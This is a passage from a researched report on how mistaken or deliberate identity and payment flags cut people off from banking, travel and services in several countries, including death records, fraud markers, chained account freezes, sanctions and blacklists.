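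Evidence from the file itself largely supports this. *SSA Reverses Course on April DMF Additions*, an undated analysis by Berwyn Group, a company that works with death data, found nearly 6,000 deletions in one release, compared with about 200 in a normal week. Most matched the April entries, but about 407 of those entries were still active, and the company could not tell whether SSA had finished.

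The New York Times reported in July that, in the reversal, SSA had replaced the death flag with "unverified" for about 6,300 people in the system that banks use to check Social Security numbers. These people are no longer recorded as dead, but a bank may still refuse to open accounts for them, so the new flag may be almost as restrictive as the old one.

The larger list seems never to have taken effect. Schofield says that, as far as he knows, SSA had not marked the 2.7 million people as dead by the time he left in October 2025. In June 2026, an SSA official told Newsweek that the agency had not put 2.7 million names in the file, according to the Miami Herald.

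### India: deactivated numbers and failed fingerprints

India's Aadhaar authority can also deactivate a person's number if the enrolment was faulty, for example because it lacked valid documents. Officials have warned parents that a child's number may stop working if the child turns seven without having given fingerprints and iris scans. A deactivated number fails every electronic identity check, but a service that accepts other papers can still serve the holder.

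A further ground for deactivation, added in 2023, covers foreigners who no longer meet the conditions for staying in India. In February 2024, residents of West Bengal received letters saying the authority had already deactivated their Aadhaar numbers under this rule. Many said they were Indian citizens. The state's chief minister, Mamata Banerjee, protested that they would lose welfare payments. The authority replied that it had not cancelled any Aadhaar number, while a national minister, Shantanu Thakur, blamed a technical fault and promised to restore the numbers.

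The largest group of deactivated numbers belongs to people recorded as dead. By November 2025, the authority had deactivated more than 20 million of these numbers after comparing its records with death registrations and other government data. It did not say how many belonged to living people. If the error rate were the same as for American death reports, about 53,000 living people would have had their numbers deactivated, but Haryana's experience with pensions suggests that Indian records can be much less reliable.

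People who have not been flagged can also lose a service if they cannot pass an identity check. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the state of Jharkhand, described in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020). The state was introducing fingerprint checks at shops that supply subsidised food, and the researchers randomly chose which of 132 sub-districts would start first. About 15 million people received subsidised food in the areas studied.

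The checks alone did not reduce theft from the programme, and they made collecting food slightly more costly for the average household. Households that had not yet linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10 per cent less. The state later used the electronic sales records to cut deliveries to shops that should still have had grain in stock. Theft and the amount of food people received then both fell sharply.

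These results measure exclusion caused by a missing link or a failed check. Nobody had marked the families as suspicious, and a household that failed one month could succeed the next, or send another member to the shop. The trial therefore did not measure the harm from a deactivated number. That harm is probably greater per person, because trying again would not help.

### Britain's online immigration status

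Most foreign residents of Britain now depend on one online record. The government replaced their residence cards with eVisas, and most of the cards expired at the end of 2024. To start a job or rent a home in England, a resident logs in and generates a code. The employer or landlord enters it on a government website and sees the person's photo and rights. Airlines can check the same status before they let a passenger board.

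In March 2024 the Guardian reported that internal Home Office documents listed more than 76,000 people with the wrong name, photo or immigration status. Some records had merged the details of two people. Because these were errors rather than decisions to restrict anyone, nobody had a reason to notify the people affected. A resident might learn of the problem only when a new employer opened the page and saw someone else's photo.

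An employer who hires someone who lacks permission to work can face a penalty of up to £60,000 per worker, and so has little incentive to take the resident's word. An error on a printed card would have the same effect, but a database fault could not change a card that was correct when issued.

### Comparing the four countries

| System | What triggers the loss | Reach | Notice | Time to restoration |
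|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, blocked card | Suspected ineligibility, a database match or a court order | Banking, passports, travel, work and new phone lines | Required by law, but often missing or late | Two weeks in some court orders, after waits of two to ten years |
| United States, mistaken death entry | A wrong death report | Banking, credit, benefits and work | Often none before a service refuses | Can take weeks at SSA, longer elsewhere |
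| United States, April 2025 entries | A request from the homeland security department | The same | None known | About two months for most; "unverified" afterwards |
| India, deactivated number | Faulty enrolment, a recorded death or doubtful residence | Services that require an Aadhaar check | A letter, sometimes after the event | No general figure |
| Britain, wrong online status | A merged or inaccurate record | Work, renting and travel | None, because nobody has made a decision | Depends on when the Home Office corrects the record |

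Pakistan's blocks last longest in these examples, even though its live checks should make restoration almost immediate. The delay comes from deciding whether the person is entitled to the card. In the Hyderabad case that quoted the Islamabad judgment, a court blocked Muhammad Adeel's card in January 2024 at the first hearing, without notice or reasons. A higher court did not set that order aside until May 2026, although the creditor's lawyer admitted that the request for Adeel's arrest, made in the same document, had not followed the proper procedure.

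In the United States, SSA reversed most of the April 2025 entries in about two months. But banks and credit bureaus hold their own copies, so the delay for someone wrongly recorded as dead may continue after SSA corrects its file.

Notice would help most where the flag depends on a claim the person can easily disprove. Someone SSA has listed as dead could answer a letter, and a British resident could recognise a wrong photo at once. Notice would help Bibi Naseema less, because she has to find documents from before 1979. Keeping her card working until the board decides would help her more than an earlier warning.

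## Payments: closures, shared fraud markers and chained freezes

A person whose identity record is correct can still lose wages, card payments and an electronic login if a bank closes or freezes their account. Most of the cases below are errors or side effects of lawful campaigns against fraud. However, the United States has deliberately used the payment system against named people in its sanctions on international judges, and there is a dispute in the country over whether banks have deliberately shut out customers for their politics.

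### Why closing an account is the cheap option

When monitoring software flags a customer, the bank can investigate, do nothing or close the account. Suppose an ordinary account earns the bank £50 a year, and an account run by a criminal costs it £5,000 in refunds, penalties and staff time. If *p* is the chance that the flagged customer is a criminal, keeping the account costs the bank *p* × £5,000 on average, and closing it costs (1 − *p*) × £50 in lost profit. The bank therefore saves money by closing flagged accounts once *p* is above about 1 per cent, even if nearly 99 in 100 of those customers are honest.

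Now suppose that a closure costs an honest customer £1,000 in missed bills, lost work and wasted time. The bank does not pay this, but if it did, closing the account would make sense only when *p* was above about 17 per cent. The fraud detector in the earlier example was right about 15 per cent of the accounts it flagged, which is between the two thresholds. Closing those accounts therefore benefits the bank but leaves the bank and its customers worse off overall.

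By the same arithmetic, at 15 per cent the bank has no financial reason to review flagged accounts. Closing them all costs it an average of £42.50 per account in lost profit, while a review that would separate the honest customers from the criminals costs £100. If the customers' losses are included, the review would prevent about £890 of harm per account.

These amounts are invented, and real banks also have to consider complaints, compensation and the cost of losing many customers at once. But the imbalance exists wherever the bank bears the consequences of a missed crime and the customer bears those of a false alarm.

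Secrecy makes a false alarm harder to correct. Many countries forbid banks from telling customers that they have been reported as suspicious, because a money launderer could use the warning to move the funds. Staff may therefore refuse to explain a closure, and an honest customer does not know which invoice or payslip would resolve the suspicion.

Secrecy can have limits, however. Svensk författningssamling's *SFS 2026:333* (2026), a Swedish law on giving information to criminal investigators, normally requires an order of silence to have an end date, which the authorities can extend. They must lift the order once its purpose no longer justifies it. The High Court in the Indian state of Kerala lets a bank freeze a suspicious account without warning but requires it to send the customer written reasons afterwards, according to Chambers' *Financial Crime 2026* (2026).

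### The American dispute over political closures

Banks' wide discretion has led to a political argument in the United States over "debanking", the refusal or withdrawal of banking services. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "fair banking". It required federal regulators to examine whether banks had discriminated against customers because of their political or religious beliefs or lawful business, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC Issues Preliminary Findings on Its Supervisory Review* (2025) explains. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reviewed the nine largest.

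In preliminary findings in December 2025, the OCC accused the nine largest national banks of making "inappropriate distinctions" among customers, but *OCC Flags Debanking Practices at Nine Large Banks* (2025) notes that it gave no examples of individual customers. The full report came out in October 2026. According to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), the banks had restricted whole industries, including coal, firearms and oil exploration, and had applied broad "reputation risk" policies without clear standards.

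This time the OCC described specific cases, involving customers on both the left and the right. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) reports that PNC refused a line of credit to a media company in 2021 after employees objected to its conservative owners' views. Capital One declined to serve abortion rights groups and a gun rights organisation. JPMorgan Chase repeatedly turned down a conservative retailer, and bank employees later altered internal records to remove references to the retailer's politics.

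Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, called the evidence of discrimination "irrefutable". Critics doubt the agency's motives, and experts quoted in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) say reputation risk is a real concern for banks. The president also has a personal stake, since he is suing JPMorgan for closing his accounts. The bank denies doing so for political reasons.

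According to the OCC's report, political views entered into some banks' decisions, but the agency could not determine how often, even after reviewing nearly 100,000 complaints and 420,000 pages of documents. Politics did not cause the outcome in every case it listed. TD Bank's staff raised concerns about an anti-immigration group's views while considering it for a loan, but the group withdrew because it did not qualify. The OCC accepts that rules against money laundering can justify a refusal, but warns that banks can also use them as a pretext.

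JPMorgan agreed with the administration on one point, that years of regulatory scrutiny had made banks excessively cautious, as we would expect from the arithmetic above. Banks now face pressure in the opposite direction too, and Mondaq's *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings From Debanking Investigation* warns that regulators may later punish them for having followed today's rules.

The dispute shows that banks can exclude the same customers without sharing a database. If several large banks adopt similar policies towards gun shops, each may refuse the same shop, even if none of them has told the others anything.

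### Britain's shared fraud markers

Banks also share flags directly. In Britain, many belong to Cifas, a non-profit organisation whose members file cases of suspected fraud in a common database and check customers against it. A member that files a marker has usually already refused or closed an account, and other members can see the reason in the marker.

Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles* set four conditions for filing a case:

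- there are reasonable grounds to believe that somebody committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime
- the evidence is clear, relevant and rigorous
- the conduct fits one of the database's defined case types
- the member has refused, withdrawn or ended a product because of the fraud, with some exceptions

This standard requires more than a computer-generated alert, but much less than a criminal court would. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3619227*, a Halifax bank customer complained that a marker had stopped her from getting credit from other lenders. The ombudsman, who settles disputes between customers and financial firms, explained that a marker requires neither proof of fraud nor a conviction, and agreed with an investigator whose view the customer had rejected.

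Each member considers its own appetite for risk and the product in question when deciding how to respond to a marker, according to Cifas' *National Fraud Database Legitimate Interests Assessment*. A marker may therefore block a loan at one bank and only prompt questions at another. Cifas' *Information for Consumers* describes a separate database that members use to share details of dishonest or seriously improper conduct by employees and job applicants. A dismissal at one bank can therefore count against someone applying for work at another.

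Cifas can keep a record for up to six years, so each service that refuses a person for that whole period adds about 2,190 service-days to the blast radius. Victims of impersonation or account takeover get a different marker, which is meant to protect them and lasts 13 months. Cifas tells consumers that only these victim markers appear on credit reports, so a person suspected of fraud can have a clean credit report and no idea why banks are turning them away.

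Mr O, the complainant in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5854936*, learned of his marker only when he applied for a bank account. He had sought finance through a third party, and the lender considered his application fraudulent. He says that the lender never contacted him, and that he could have supplied emails and CCTV footage. An investigator found that the lender had met the standard for a marker. Whether or not the application was fraudulent, asking him about it first would have taken the lender little effort and might have avoided a long dispute.

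Someone who suspects a fraud marker can ask Cifas for a copy of their data. But if a firm has recorded only their phone number or email address, in connection with another suspected fraud, Cifas will report that it has no information about them, even though that record may still be causing refusals. Cifas advises people in this position to contact the firm. The new owner of a reassigned phone number could presumably face refusals for the same reason.

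Customers first challenge a marker with the member that filed it, according to Mondaq's *Cifas markers and how to challenge them*, and can go to the ombudsman if they are still dissatisfied. Some cases are hard to judge even with all the documents available. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6033027*, the ombudsman wondered whether the lender NewDay had been too hasty, given how unclear the events were, though a fraudulent invoice counted in NewDay's favour. These three decisions don't show how often complaints succeed, since firms may remove the weakest markers before a case reaches an ombudsman's decision.

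### Brazil's markers on instant payments

Pix, the instant payment system run by Brazil's central bank, has a directory that links users' phone numbers, email addresses and tax numbers to their accounts. Banks and other payment providers can record suspected fraud in the same directory. According to the central bank's *Guia MED*, a provider may enter a marker when it has a "well-founded suspicion" about a transaction. The marker attaches to the user and, where relevant, to the payment key used in the transaction, such as a phone number.

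A typical case runs as follows:

1. A customer tells her provider that a payment was a fraud.
2. Her provider sends a notice to the recipient's provider. According to Banco Central do Brasil's *Anexo IN 766* (2026), it has 80 days to do so.
3. The recipient's provider has seven days to analyse the notice.
4. If it confirms the fraud, the marker goes into the directory.

If an incoming payment looks fraudulent, the recipient's provider can also act sooner by holding the money for up to 72 hours, so it can investigate before placing a fraud marker on anyone.

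The effect reaches people who have never dealt with either provider. *Possible Fraud Alert in PIX Transactions*, a help page from the payments app DolarApp, says that financial institutions must warn customers or block the payment when the recipient's tax number or account has a marker. Customers of a shopkeeper with a false marker may therefore see a fraud warning when they try to pay. Some will presumably abandon the purchase, and the shopkeeper has no way to tell them that the warning is wrong.

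| | Cifas fraud marker | Pix fraud marker |
|---|---|---|
| Who enters it | A member organisation | A payment provider, often the recipient's own |
| Standard of proof | Reasonable grounds, with clear, relevant and rigorous evidence | Well-founded suspicion |
| Who sees it or its effects | Other members | Other providers, and payers through warnings |
| How it ends | After up to six years, or earlier if a challenge succeeds | The customer's own provider can cancel it |

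In the Brazilian procedure, a second institution that knows the accused customer reviews the accusation before the marker takes effect, whereas under the Cifas rules the member that suffered the suspected fraud also judges the evidence. Removal should also be easier in Brazil, because an earlier version of the Banco Central do Brasil guide allows a provider to cancel a marker on its own customer at any time. That helps only if the provider is willing to review its own decision, and it has the same incentive to be cautious as any other bank.

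### Following the money too far

Markers identify a suspect, while a chained freeze follows stolen money from account to account and blocks whoever received it. Thieves pass the money through *mule accounts*, whose holders knowingly or unknowingly let criminals use them, so the money will be gone if the police wait for proof.

In this hypothetical case, a thief in India tricks someone into sending 90,000 rupees to a mule, who splits the money among three other mules. One of those three buys a phone.

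| Layer | Account holder | Received (rupees) | Balance now (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First mule | 90,000 | 0 |
| 2 | Second mule | 30,000 | 0 |
| 3 | Phone shop | 12,000 | 150,000 |
| 4 | Shop's supplier | 10,000 | 400,000 |
| 5 | Supplier's driver | 8,000 | 15,000 |
| 6 | Grocer | 800 | 40,000 |

Everyone from layer 3 onwards is innocent and gave something in return for the money. If the police freeze every account in the table, they block 605,000 rupees belonging to these four people, and nothing belonging to the mules, who have emptied their accounts.

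If the police held only the amount that each account received, the total held would fall to 30,800 rupees. That is still more than the 12,000 rupees of stolen money that reached the shop, because the shop, the supplier, the driver and the grocer would each have money held over the same original payment. The driver would also lose the use of more than half of his balance.

The number of accounts can grow quickly with each layer. If every account paid three new ones, the tenth layer would contain 19,683 accounts and all ten layers together would contain 29,524. If the stolen money were split equally, each account in the tenth layer would be left with less than five rupees of it, which is very weak evidence of a crime.

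### India's cyber-police freezes

Indian freezes do reach that far. LiveLaw's *Problem With CFCFRMS* describes a firm that lost access to 1.35 million rupees because of two transactions at layers 9 and 10 of a trail. One was an advance from a genuine client and the other a transfer from the firm's own account. A national platform that links police forces with banks had marked the accounts automatically. Police did not answer the firm's calls and emails, and a formal request for information got no response for months.

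A single police inquiry in Faridabad, near Delhi, led to freezes on more than 36,000 accounts across the country. Court Kutchehry's *Nationwide freeze after Faridabad cyber fraud* (2025) reports that some holders had received as little as 826 rupees. The police asked for a central way to review the freezes because automated blocking had affected innocent customers.

Cybercrime officials told The Mainstream (2026) that they receive hundreds of complaints a month from small shopkeepers whose accounts were frozen after routine payments. To get their accounts unfrozen, many have to travel to the police station handling the original case, in another district or state. One account holder with more than 100,000 rupees blocked visited local police repeatedly without success. He went to the High Court in January 2025, and it ordered the bank to unfreeze the account because the police needed a magistrate's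 approval before freezing it.

Other courts have focused on how much money is held. Kerala High Court's *WP(C) No. 3982 of 2026* (2026) describes that court's usual solution: the customer keeps using the account and the bank holds only the sum named by the police, unless the bank itself suspects the customer. According to LiveLaw, the Allahabad High Court in northern India similarly ruled that police who have identified a disputed amount cannot ordinarily freeze the rest of the account, and it told banks to follow a new Home Affairs Ministry procedure for complaints.

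So people who can afford a lawyer have had a good chance of recovering most of their money, but a grocer with 800 rupees on hold is not going to hire one. National rules would help more. In August 2026 India's Supreme Court gave the central bank four weeks to circulate a standard procedure for accounts linked to cyber fraud, according to The Hitavada's *SC issues directions against cyber scams* (2026).

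### Thailand's 2025 campaign

Thai authorities ran into the same problem within a few weeks. Police and banks had widened their tracing of money from mule accounts, an official at the Bank of Thailand, the central bank, explained in The Nation's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks* (2025). In September 2025 the banks flagged an average of about 10,000 accounts a week, according to Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* (2025). Thai market traders take much of their income through QR codes, so a trader could unknowingly receive stolen money as payment for an ordinary sale.

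Officials and the press described the freezes differently. The Star's *Thailand's Digital Economy and Society Ministry explains money trail suspension* (2025) quotes a senior official who insisted that the measure held only the suspect money and left other transactions alone. Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) reported that the sweep had affected thousands of innocent people and frozen the accounts of ordinary merchants and workers. Some banks may have blocked more than the rules required. Also, if a trader's whole balance came from the suspect payment, a hold on that money would have had the same effect as freezing the balance.

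The banks promised to release innocent people's money within four hours to one working day, instead of three to seven days, and to notify affected customers by text message or in their banking app. The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025) adds that the banks were developing a system to find and unblock innocent accounts before anyone complained.

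By then, people whose accounts had not been frozen were also afraid of the freezes. *Lawmakers aim to end wrongful bank account freezes* (The Phuket News, 2025) includes a photograph of a Bangkok stall with a "cash only" sign. *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (Thairath, 2026) reports that the central bank later attributed that month's unusually large cash withdrawals to worry about the freezes. Traders who stopped taking digital payments lost some of the convenience of a bank account although nobody had flagged them, and they do not appear in a count of frozen accounts.

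Thailand has since tightened its rules again. Thairath reported that under measures due in August and September 2026, fraud at one bank would also lead other banks to suspend the person's accounts. Officials acknowledged that innocent people might be affected, and told them to ring a hotline, prove their identity and ask the bank for a prompt review. The shorter waits reduce the harm from each mistake, but suspension at every bank leaves customers with no other account to use while they wait.

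### When the bank also issues the identity

In Sweden, a person whose bank account is closed can also lose their main login. Banks there issue BankID, an electronic identity that Swedes used 7.9 billion times in 2025. To get one, a person needs a Swedish personal number and must be a customer of one of the ten issuing banks, according to the government's bill for a state alternative, Regeringen's *En statlig e-legitimation* (2026). Nearly everyone of working age uses the mobile version.

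Suppose one of these banks closes a woman's only account after a false fraud alert, and no one shares the flag. She still loses the BankID that bank issued. She also loses Swish, the mobile payment service, because its terms, as published by Law Insider, tie it to a bank account and an identity method, currently BankID. She can no longer use BankID to log in to the tax agency or the social insurance agency. According to the bill, people may also need an electronic identity to buy bus or train tickets.

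Another of the ten banks may accept her and give her a new digital identity. She could also use Freja+, a private alternative that does not require a bank account, although not every service takes it. The tax agency's identity card is little help because, in practice, people can use its login only with the tax agency.

Svenskar i Världen's *Säkerställ utlandssvenskarnas tillgång till BankID och banktjänster* (2025), a paper by an association for Swedes abroad, warns that citizens who involuntarily lose a Swedish account also risk losing BankID. The government has said that moving outside the European Economic Area is not a sufficient reason for a bank to close a basic payment account.

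Contracts partly determine whether a digital identity depends on a bank account. Norway has its own BankID, and in *FinKN 2024-134* (2024), the country's financial complaints board, Finansklagenemnda, considered the case of a customer who had moved his savings to a bank with better terms. The new bank did not offer BankID, and the old one cancelled his because he was no longer a customer. The board decided in his favour.

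Sweden's response is SverigeID, a state identity that the police began issuing on 1 December 2026. It costs 500 kronor, requires a visit to the police and does not depend on a bank. The law lists the grounds for withdrawing it, such as incorrect information, security reasons or an invalid identity card. The holder can appeal to a court, but a withdrawal takes effect immediately, so an appeal does not in itself keep the login working.

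For now, SverigeID would barely help the woman in the example. At launch it works only on the police website, and the police expect more government services to accept it during 2027, according to Teige's *Sweden Adds a State Digital ID* (2026). Private companies cannot yet connect to it, and banks have no general duty to accept it, according to Realtid's *Fiasko hotar statens utmanare till Bank-id* (2026). Three large agencies have asked for exemptions from the required technical system. The tax agency estimates that joining that system would take two years, while connecting through its own system would take a couple of weeks.

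The tax agency's identity cards are a discouraging precedent. The agency has issued them with an electronic login since 2009, but the banks' association says that banks have never used it. *Payments Report 2026* (2026), from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, argues that the state identity should also work in the private sector. Until it does, Swedes who lose their bank account will still have the state identity, but they won't be able to use it for most of what their bank-issued one gave access to.

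### Judges on an American sanctions list

On 20 August 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court in The Hague. According to *US sanctions turn International Criminal Court judge’s daily life into a nightmare* (Corlin, 2026), the reason was the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The US government condemned the warrant and regards the sanctions as a lawful response. It listed Guillou deliberately, not because of mistaken identity or faulty software.

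The consequences reached well beyond the United States. Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal closed Guillou's accounts at once. heise online's *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA* reports that companies such as Expedia cancelled his bookings even for hotels in France, and that he compared his situation to going back to the 1990s. According to JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions*, another judge, Beti Hohler, told members of the European Parliament that she had lost her Apple ID and iCloud storage too. Other logins may depend on the email and saved passwords in an Apple account.

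Payment cards are a particular weakness because many European banks issue cards that run on the American networks Visa and Mastercard. Verfassungsblog (2025) notes that sanctioned judges can no longer use services from such companies, and that the sanctions also disrupt the judges' dealings with European firms. Some of those firms go further than the law requires. For example, a European bank that the sanctions do not directly bind may close a judge's account to protect its US business.

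## Official blacklists that reach across sectors

The sanctions on the judges spread because companies in many countries chose, or felt obliged, to refuse them service. China, Russia and Singapore run official lists that are meant to restrict a person in several unrelated sectors at once. Most entries are lawful penalties, pressure to obey an order, or precautions against another crime. But a mistaken entry restricts a person as widely as a correct one, and officials in one Chinese city deliberately misused a system of this kind.

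### China's court list of defaulters

In 2013 China's Supreme People's Court created a public list of people who defy court judgments, usually by not paying a debt. A court can list someone who refuses to pay despite being able to, hides assets, lies about their property, or breaks an order limiting their spending. People who cannot pay are not supposed to be on the list, although a court may still limit their spending.

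A listed person may not:

- fly, or take the fastest trains
- stay in starred hotels or go on holiday trips
- buy property, or a car that is not needed for work
- send a child to an expensive private school

Listed people can also lose access to loans, government contracts and senior company posts. The travel ban relies on a copied list of debtors' identity numbers, which the courts pass on. Passengers need an identity number to book, so the booking system blocks sales to anyone on the list.

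On most grounds, a listing lasts two years, and a court can extend it by one to three years for violence or repeated misconduct. An entry for simply refusing to pay has no fixed end, but the court must remove it within three working days once the debtor pays or the creditor asks the court to remove it. Someone who disputes an entry applies first to the same court, which has 15 days to examine the objection. They can then go to a higher court. The entry stays in force in the meantime.

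Everyone on the list can still take slower trains. A court can lift the travel ban for up to a month in an emergency, such as a serious illness or a funeral. When a court seizes a debtor's money, it must leave enough for the family's basic needs.

According to court data, about 8.5 million people were on the list in late 2023, up from 5.7 million in early 2020. The Supreme People's Court reports that courts made about 2.46 million new entries in 2024, 23 per cent fewer than the year before. About 2.82 million were cleared that year through what it calls credit repair. These figures count entries, so a debtor with several cases can appear more than once.

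### Local scores and the supposed national one

China's flight bans come mainly from the court list, which does not use points. The government does not give every citizen a single score that decides whether they can board a plane, though many people outside China believe it does. "Social credit" is a loose name for many separate records, most of them about companies. Foreign reports have often confused these records with Sesame Credit, a private score that works more like a loyalty scheme.

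Some cities did try scoring their residents. The best known is Rongcheng, on the east coast, where each adult started with 1,000 points. Residents lost points for traffic offences and other violations, and earned them by volunteering and donating. Those with high scores got small benefits, such as a heating discount or bicycle hire without a deposit, while those with low scores could face closer official scrutiny.

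In 2019 a senior planning official said cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them. Rongcheng revised its rules in 2021, reportedly making personal scoring voluntary. The pilots therefore never had the reach of the court list, but they worried foreign lawmakers enough that the EU banned some forms of social scoring.

The central government has also tried to stop local agencies from inventing penalties. Since 2021 it has published a catalogue of permitted penalties, each of which needs a basis in law or national policy. It issued a new edition in 2025. Provinces can add penalties only through their own legislation.

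Under a State Council plan of June 2025, agencies should not normally publish minor violations. Ordinary violations stay public for three months to a year, and serious ones for one to three years. New national rules on credit repair took effect in April 2026. These changes mainly concern administrative records such as fines, and the court list keeps its own removal rules.

### Joint penalties for phone and bank fraud

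A separate Chinese scheme closely resembles Singapore's. A 2022 law against telecom and online fraud lets police act against people who sell, rent or lend their phone lines or bank accounts. Joint rules in force since December 2024 restrict these people's banking and phone service and add a mark to their credit records.

The penalties last three years for people convicted of fraud or related crimes, and two years for people who city-level police found had supplied phone lines or accounts. Before these rules, a central bank instruction barred such people from online banking for five years. People under the penalties cannot open new accounts or send most payments online, but they can still use a bank counter and keep one phone line that was not involved in the fraud.

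People on a blacklist can appeal to the police. Someone given the two-year penalty may never have been before a judge, in which case the police hear the first appeal against their own finding.

### Zhengzhou: a health flag used against bank customers

During the pandemic, people in China had to show a health code on their phones to enter shops, stations and offices. A green code let them in, while a red code, which meant a suspected risk of infection, could bar them from almost every public place at once.

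In April 2022 several small rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. In June, customers travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money. When they scanned the QR codes posted at the city's entry points, their health codes turned red. The codes of travelling companions who had no money in the banks stayed green.

The city's investigation found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Of these, 446 had scanned a code on arriving in Zhengzhou. The other 871 had not been there, but had scanned a picture of a Zhengzhou code that someone sent them. Their red codes must have depended on who they were rather than where they had been.

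This was a deliberate use of an identity system against a group. It required no new blacklist, because every shop and station already checked the colour before letting people in. A station guard saw only the colour, so he could not tell a protester from someone who might be infected. A depositor could not clear the code with a negative test. The city disciplined five officials and removed the most senior from his post.

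### Russia's draft register

Russia's register is meant to make men report for military service. Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as ‘nonsense.’* (2026) explains that in 2022 a man who ignored a mobilisation summons risked only a fine of 3,000 roubles. Parliament has since raised the maximum fine tenfold and, in April 2023, added "temporary measures" to the law on military duty.

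According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Tightens Border Controls on Draft-Age Men With Expanded FSB Powers* (2025), the register combines men's addresses with their employment, education, tax, pension, medical and court records. A summons then works as follows:

1. An enlistment office posts the summons in the register. The man normally also sees it on Gosuslugi, the state services website.
2. He may no longer leave Russia.
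3. Seven days after the posting, the law treats the summons as delivered, whether or not he has read it.
4. If he has still not reported 20 days after the date in the summons, he may not register a business or as self-employed, buy or sell property, register a vehicle, drive, or take out a loan.

Sources disagree about when the second step, the travel ban, begins. *Delivery of conscription summonses*, from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), dates it from the posting, while The Moscow Times dates it from the deemed delivery a week later. People without an account on the website are not exempt. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the penalties apply even to people who do not use the internet, and that regional governments can add others, such as suspending social benefits.

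Each restriction relies on a different agency. The Russian Interior Ministry's *Об утверждении Порядка ограничения права на управление транспортными средствами* (2023) uses a decision generated in the register as the basis for limiting a person's right to drive.

The travel ban has no end date. According to ThePrint, it lasts until the man reports to an enlistment office. *Russia automatically bans men from leaving country after missing military enlistment summons*, from the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, says only a visit in person can lift it. He could go to court, but if he is stopped at an airport, he will miss his flight long before a judge hears the case. The listed restrictions do not close existing bank accounts, stop wages or cut off phones, so he keeps these, but the law does not guarantee them.

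A rule in force since November 2025 slightly limits the ban by requiring the reporting date to fall within 30 days of the posting. Meduza's *Russia’s conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025) explains that enlistment offices could previously keep a man in the country for months by naming a distant date.

### How far the Russian restrictions take effect

For a long time, most of the bans were not enforced. The lawyer Artem Klyga told the EU agency in October 2025 that only the travel ban was in use. In a late December radio interview, he said that most men with a summons could still leave, and he told Meduza that nobody had written the rules for activating the other bans. A reader who had received a notice of restrictions in November could still borrow money.

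Enforcement at the border has since become stricter. The Moscow Times' *В России начали ограничивать выезд запасников за границу по решению военкоматов* (2026) reports figures from Idite Lesom, a group that helps men avoid the war. Between 18 and 31 August 2026, the group heard from 73 conscripts who had tried to cross the border, and 23 of them, nearly a third, could not leave. Men who expect trouble are more likely to contact such a group, so the share among all conscripts who try to cross is probably lower.

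The same report describes a false positive. A 24-year-old reservist from the Rostov region had answered a summons in November 2025, and the office had put a mobilisation order in his papers, but the register recorded that he "did not appear". On 2 September 2026 border officers at Krasnodar airport handed him a notice that he could not leave the country. He had checked the register before the trip and seen no ban. The office that made the mistake had also decided to restrict him, and he had no chance to correct the error before he reached passport control.

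Some notaries also check the flag, although the law does not require them to. In Moscow and the Samara region, some refuse to certify a power of attorney for a man of draft age unless he shows them a record from the summons or military register, according to Meduza's *Some Russian notaries won’t certify powers of attorney for draft-age men* (2026). Rights groups say notaries have no authority to demand this. One mother who asked the national notaries' chamber learned that it had issued no such instruction. Without a certified power of attorney, a man cannot send somebody else to the enlistment office, for example to contest an entry.

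Other people may escape the register. The news outlet iStories reported in December 2025 that hackers who broke into its developer's systems had revealed a function for quietly deleting men's records and cancelling their summonses. Meduza says it is unclear whom the military wants to protect this way.

In October 2026 Russia also opened a much smaller register of named people abroad. Kazakov (2026), writing for a state broadcaster in *Реестр лиц, в отношении которых введены временные ограничения, заработал в РФ*, lists the first 12 people on it, including the Kremlin critic Mikhail Khodorkovsky and the political scientist Ekaterina Schulmann. Officially, they are offenders who left the country to avoid punishment. They can lose the right to register property or a business, and the state can seize their assets. Eleven of the 12 are also on the government's list of "foreign agents".

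### Singapore's restrictions on scam mules

In Singapore, a *scam mule* is someone who lets scammers use their bank account, phone line or Singpass login, usually for money. The Singapore Police Force's *Restricting Access To Facilities For Scam Mules* announced the Facility Restriction Framework in September 2025, and the framework began the next month. It applies to people the authorities have warned, fined, prosecuted or convicted for this. It also covers people still under investigation if police think they are likely to do it again, for example because they keep applying for new phone lines.

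The restrictions cover online banking, bank cards and cash machines, and a mule can't take out a new mobile line. The government extended the restrictions to new cryptocurrency payment accounts in April 2026, and to the use of Singpass to sign up for high-risk services such as bank accounts in July 2026. The mule can still use Singpass for healthcare, retirement savings and voting.

By 30 June 2026, the framework covered 1,423 money mules, 1,439 SIM card mules and 53 companies, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *First reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026). The restrictions last one year for first-time offenders and three years for repeat offenders, according to the ministry's *Measures to Curb Money Mule Activities* (2026). Suspects remain restricted until their case ends, and police lift the restrictions if they are acquitted.

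Restricted people can still receive salaries and benefits, and can withdraw or transfer money at a bank branch, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Proportion of Arrested Scam-Related Money Mules Who Were Unwitting Accomplices* (2025). This protects their income, but it helps less if they work during branch hours or have to pay a bill online.

The police say they do not intend to charge people whom scammers genuinely tricked. However, the ministry says the police keep no data on such cases, so no one can calculate how many of the restricted people were innocent.

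### What the September 2026 law adds

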